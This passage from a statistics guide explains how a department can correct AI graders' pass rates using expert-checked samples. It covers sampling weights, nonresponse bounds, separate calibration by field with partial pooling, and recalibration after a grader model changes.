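Weights work much better when the organiser has chosen the probability of checking each answer. Suppose the department checks 60 of the 200 answers on which the AI is unsure and 40 of the other 800. If the AI's excess is 30 points on the unsure answers and 7.5 on the others, a simple average of the 100 labels gives 21 points. The correct average is 12, because unsure answers make up only a fifth of the total. Dividing each label by the probability that the department would check that answer (30% or 5%)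 corrects for this difference.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses such weights when a platform keeps changing which AI models people compare. In artificial tests, the method reduced evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. The paper also proves that some random sampling has to continue unless the AI grader is perfect. If the department stopped checking confident answers, their probability of being checked would be zero, and no weight could reveal a new error among them. When experts can refuse, nobody knows the true probabilities, so the department has to estimate them from characteristics such as topic and career stage.

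If follow-up is impossible, the department can report bounds on the pass rate that allow for the missing answers. Experts might have passed none or all of the 200, so the pass rate in the sample of 300 lies between 60/300 and 260/300, or 20% and 87%. This range requires no assumptions, but it is too wide to be useful. With the response rates of a few per cent that surveys of researchers get, it would run from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

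A modest assumption narrows the range a lot. If the AI's excess on the missing answers is between 0 and 30 points, its overall excess is between 4 and 24, and the true pass rate is between 48% and 68%, before sampling error. The department can also work backwards from the claim that more than half of the answers deserve to pass, which requires the excess on the missing answers to be below 27 points. Specialists can then discuss whether an excess that large is realistic, which is easier than debating nonresponse in general.

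### When the experts disagree

Calibration adjusts the AI's marks towards those of the experts who took part, so if those experts are too generous, the corrected marks will be too. Nagl and colleagues report that in Hufeld's study of German law exams, only 42% of the marks were within one point of the exam's average on the 18-point scale. A correction fitted to one grader's marks would have copied much of that grader's personal standards.

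With a fixed number of expert judgements, marking more items once usually estimates an average more precisely than marking fewer items twice. If two chemists would disagree on 20% of answers and 60% of answers pass, marking 100 answers once gives a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for marking 50 answers twice. But the department needs some double marking to measure how often its experts disagree, so it could have a second specialist independently mark 20 or 30 of the 100 answers.

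The number of experts matters as well as the number of answers. Suppose ten experts each mark ten random answers, and differences in their strictness give their pass rates a standard deviation of 10 points. This variation raises the standard error of the PPI estimate from 4.5 to roughly 5.5 points. Having the same ten experts mark more answers wouldn't reduce this extra error, but having 20 experts mark five each would.

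Correcting individual marks is different because the department needs to know the right mark for a particular answer, so it is worth the cost to have a second or third expert mark the answers near the pass mark.

### Separate corrections for separate fields

An excess of 12 points across a whole exam could be 4 points in organic chemistry and 20 in spectroscopy. If the two topics are equally common, subtracting 12 from both would give the right overall pass rate, but the pass rate would be 8 points too low in organic chemistry and 8 points too high in spectroscopy.

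Fiedler shows how much a grader can vary between fields. Two AI graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers by two smaller AI models to maths and biology questions from a benchmark called MMLU-Pro:

| Youden's J | Answers by Gemma 3 | Answers by Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large as grader | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 as grader | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large as grader | 0.09 | 0.38 |
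| Biology, Gemma 4 as grader | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, the graders could barely distinguish Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones, but they did much better with Qwen 2.5's. The department may therefore need to calibrate separately for each group whose work it compares, as well as for each field.

Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 in biology, but the uncorrected AI marks put it 12 to 13 points behind. Rogan-Gladen, using one set of error rates for both models, put it 22 to 33 points behind, with confidence intervals that ruled out a tie. Tuned PPI, with separate labels for each model, ranked the models correctly but overstated Gemma 3's lead as 13 to 15 points. Even in maths, where the models were almost equal, a shared Rogan-Gladen correction produced a confident but false difference.

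The same comparison would have gone wrong without any expert labels. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove that AI marks alone can rank candidates correctly on a pass or fail scale if the grader is better than chance and equally good at judging every candidate. The Rogan-Gladen equation shows that, with the error rates of such a grader fixed, the AI's pass rate rises whenever the true pass rate does. The biology graders did not meet the second condition. With three or more possible marks, even a grader that meets both conditions can leave the ranking undetermined. Vossler and colleagues therefore vary their assumptions about the grader and check whether the ranking changes. The ranking was stable on some benchmarks, including GPQA, but not on Omni-MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems.

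Correcting each topic separately requires more labels. If the department divides its 100 labels and 1,000 AI marks equally among four topics, each topic's corrected pass rate has a standard error of about 9 points. A topic with an apparent excess of 20 points might really have an excess of 10 or 30.

Partial pooling is a compromise between one correction for everything and a separate one for each topic. The department moves each topic's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the topic has fewer labels. The weight on the topic's own estimate is

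variation between topics² / (variation between topics² + topic's standard error²)

Suppose spectroscopy has 25 labels and an estimated excess of 20 points, with a standard error of 8.6. If the true excess varies between topics with a standard deviation of 5 points, the weight on spectroscopy's own estimate is 25/(25 + 74), or about 0.25. The pooled estimate is then 12 + 0.25 × 8 = 14 points. If that standard deviation is 10 points instead, the weight is 0.57 and the pooled estimate is 16.6 points.

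The department can't measure that variation well with only four topics, so it should try several values. Pooling also hides an unusual topic. If biology had contributed only a few labels to a sample that was mostly mathematics, pooling would have made the graders look acceptable on biology. Collecting more labels is safer for a topic where mistakes have serious consequences.

### After a model update

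When the model behind an AI grader changes, the old correction no longer applies. Suppose the new version passes 66% of the 1,000 answers and 66 of the 100 that experts checked. Its excess is 6 points, so the corrected pass rate is still 60%, but subtracting the old 12 points would give 54%. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned that scores for single answers are likely to change more than choices between two answers when the model changes. A department that uses pass marks should therefore be especially careful to recalibrate.

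If the exam is the same, the department can recalibrate with the blind labels it already has, and Fiedler notes that this works for both PPI and Rogan-Gladen. But it should avoid using the labelled answers to improve the AI's instructions. Otherwise the new grader may do better on those 100 answers than on the other 1,000, which would make the correction too small.

For a new exam or a different group of students, PPI needs labels from the new work. The old sensitivity and specificity may still hold for Rogan-Gladen, but the department can find out only by checking some new answers. A small check catches only large changes. With 30 new labels, the AI's excess has a standard error of about 8 points. Allowing for the uncertainty in the original figure of 12, a change of less than about 18 points would be hard to tell from chance.
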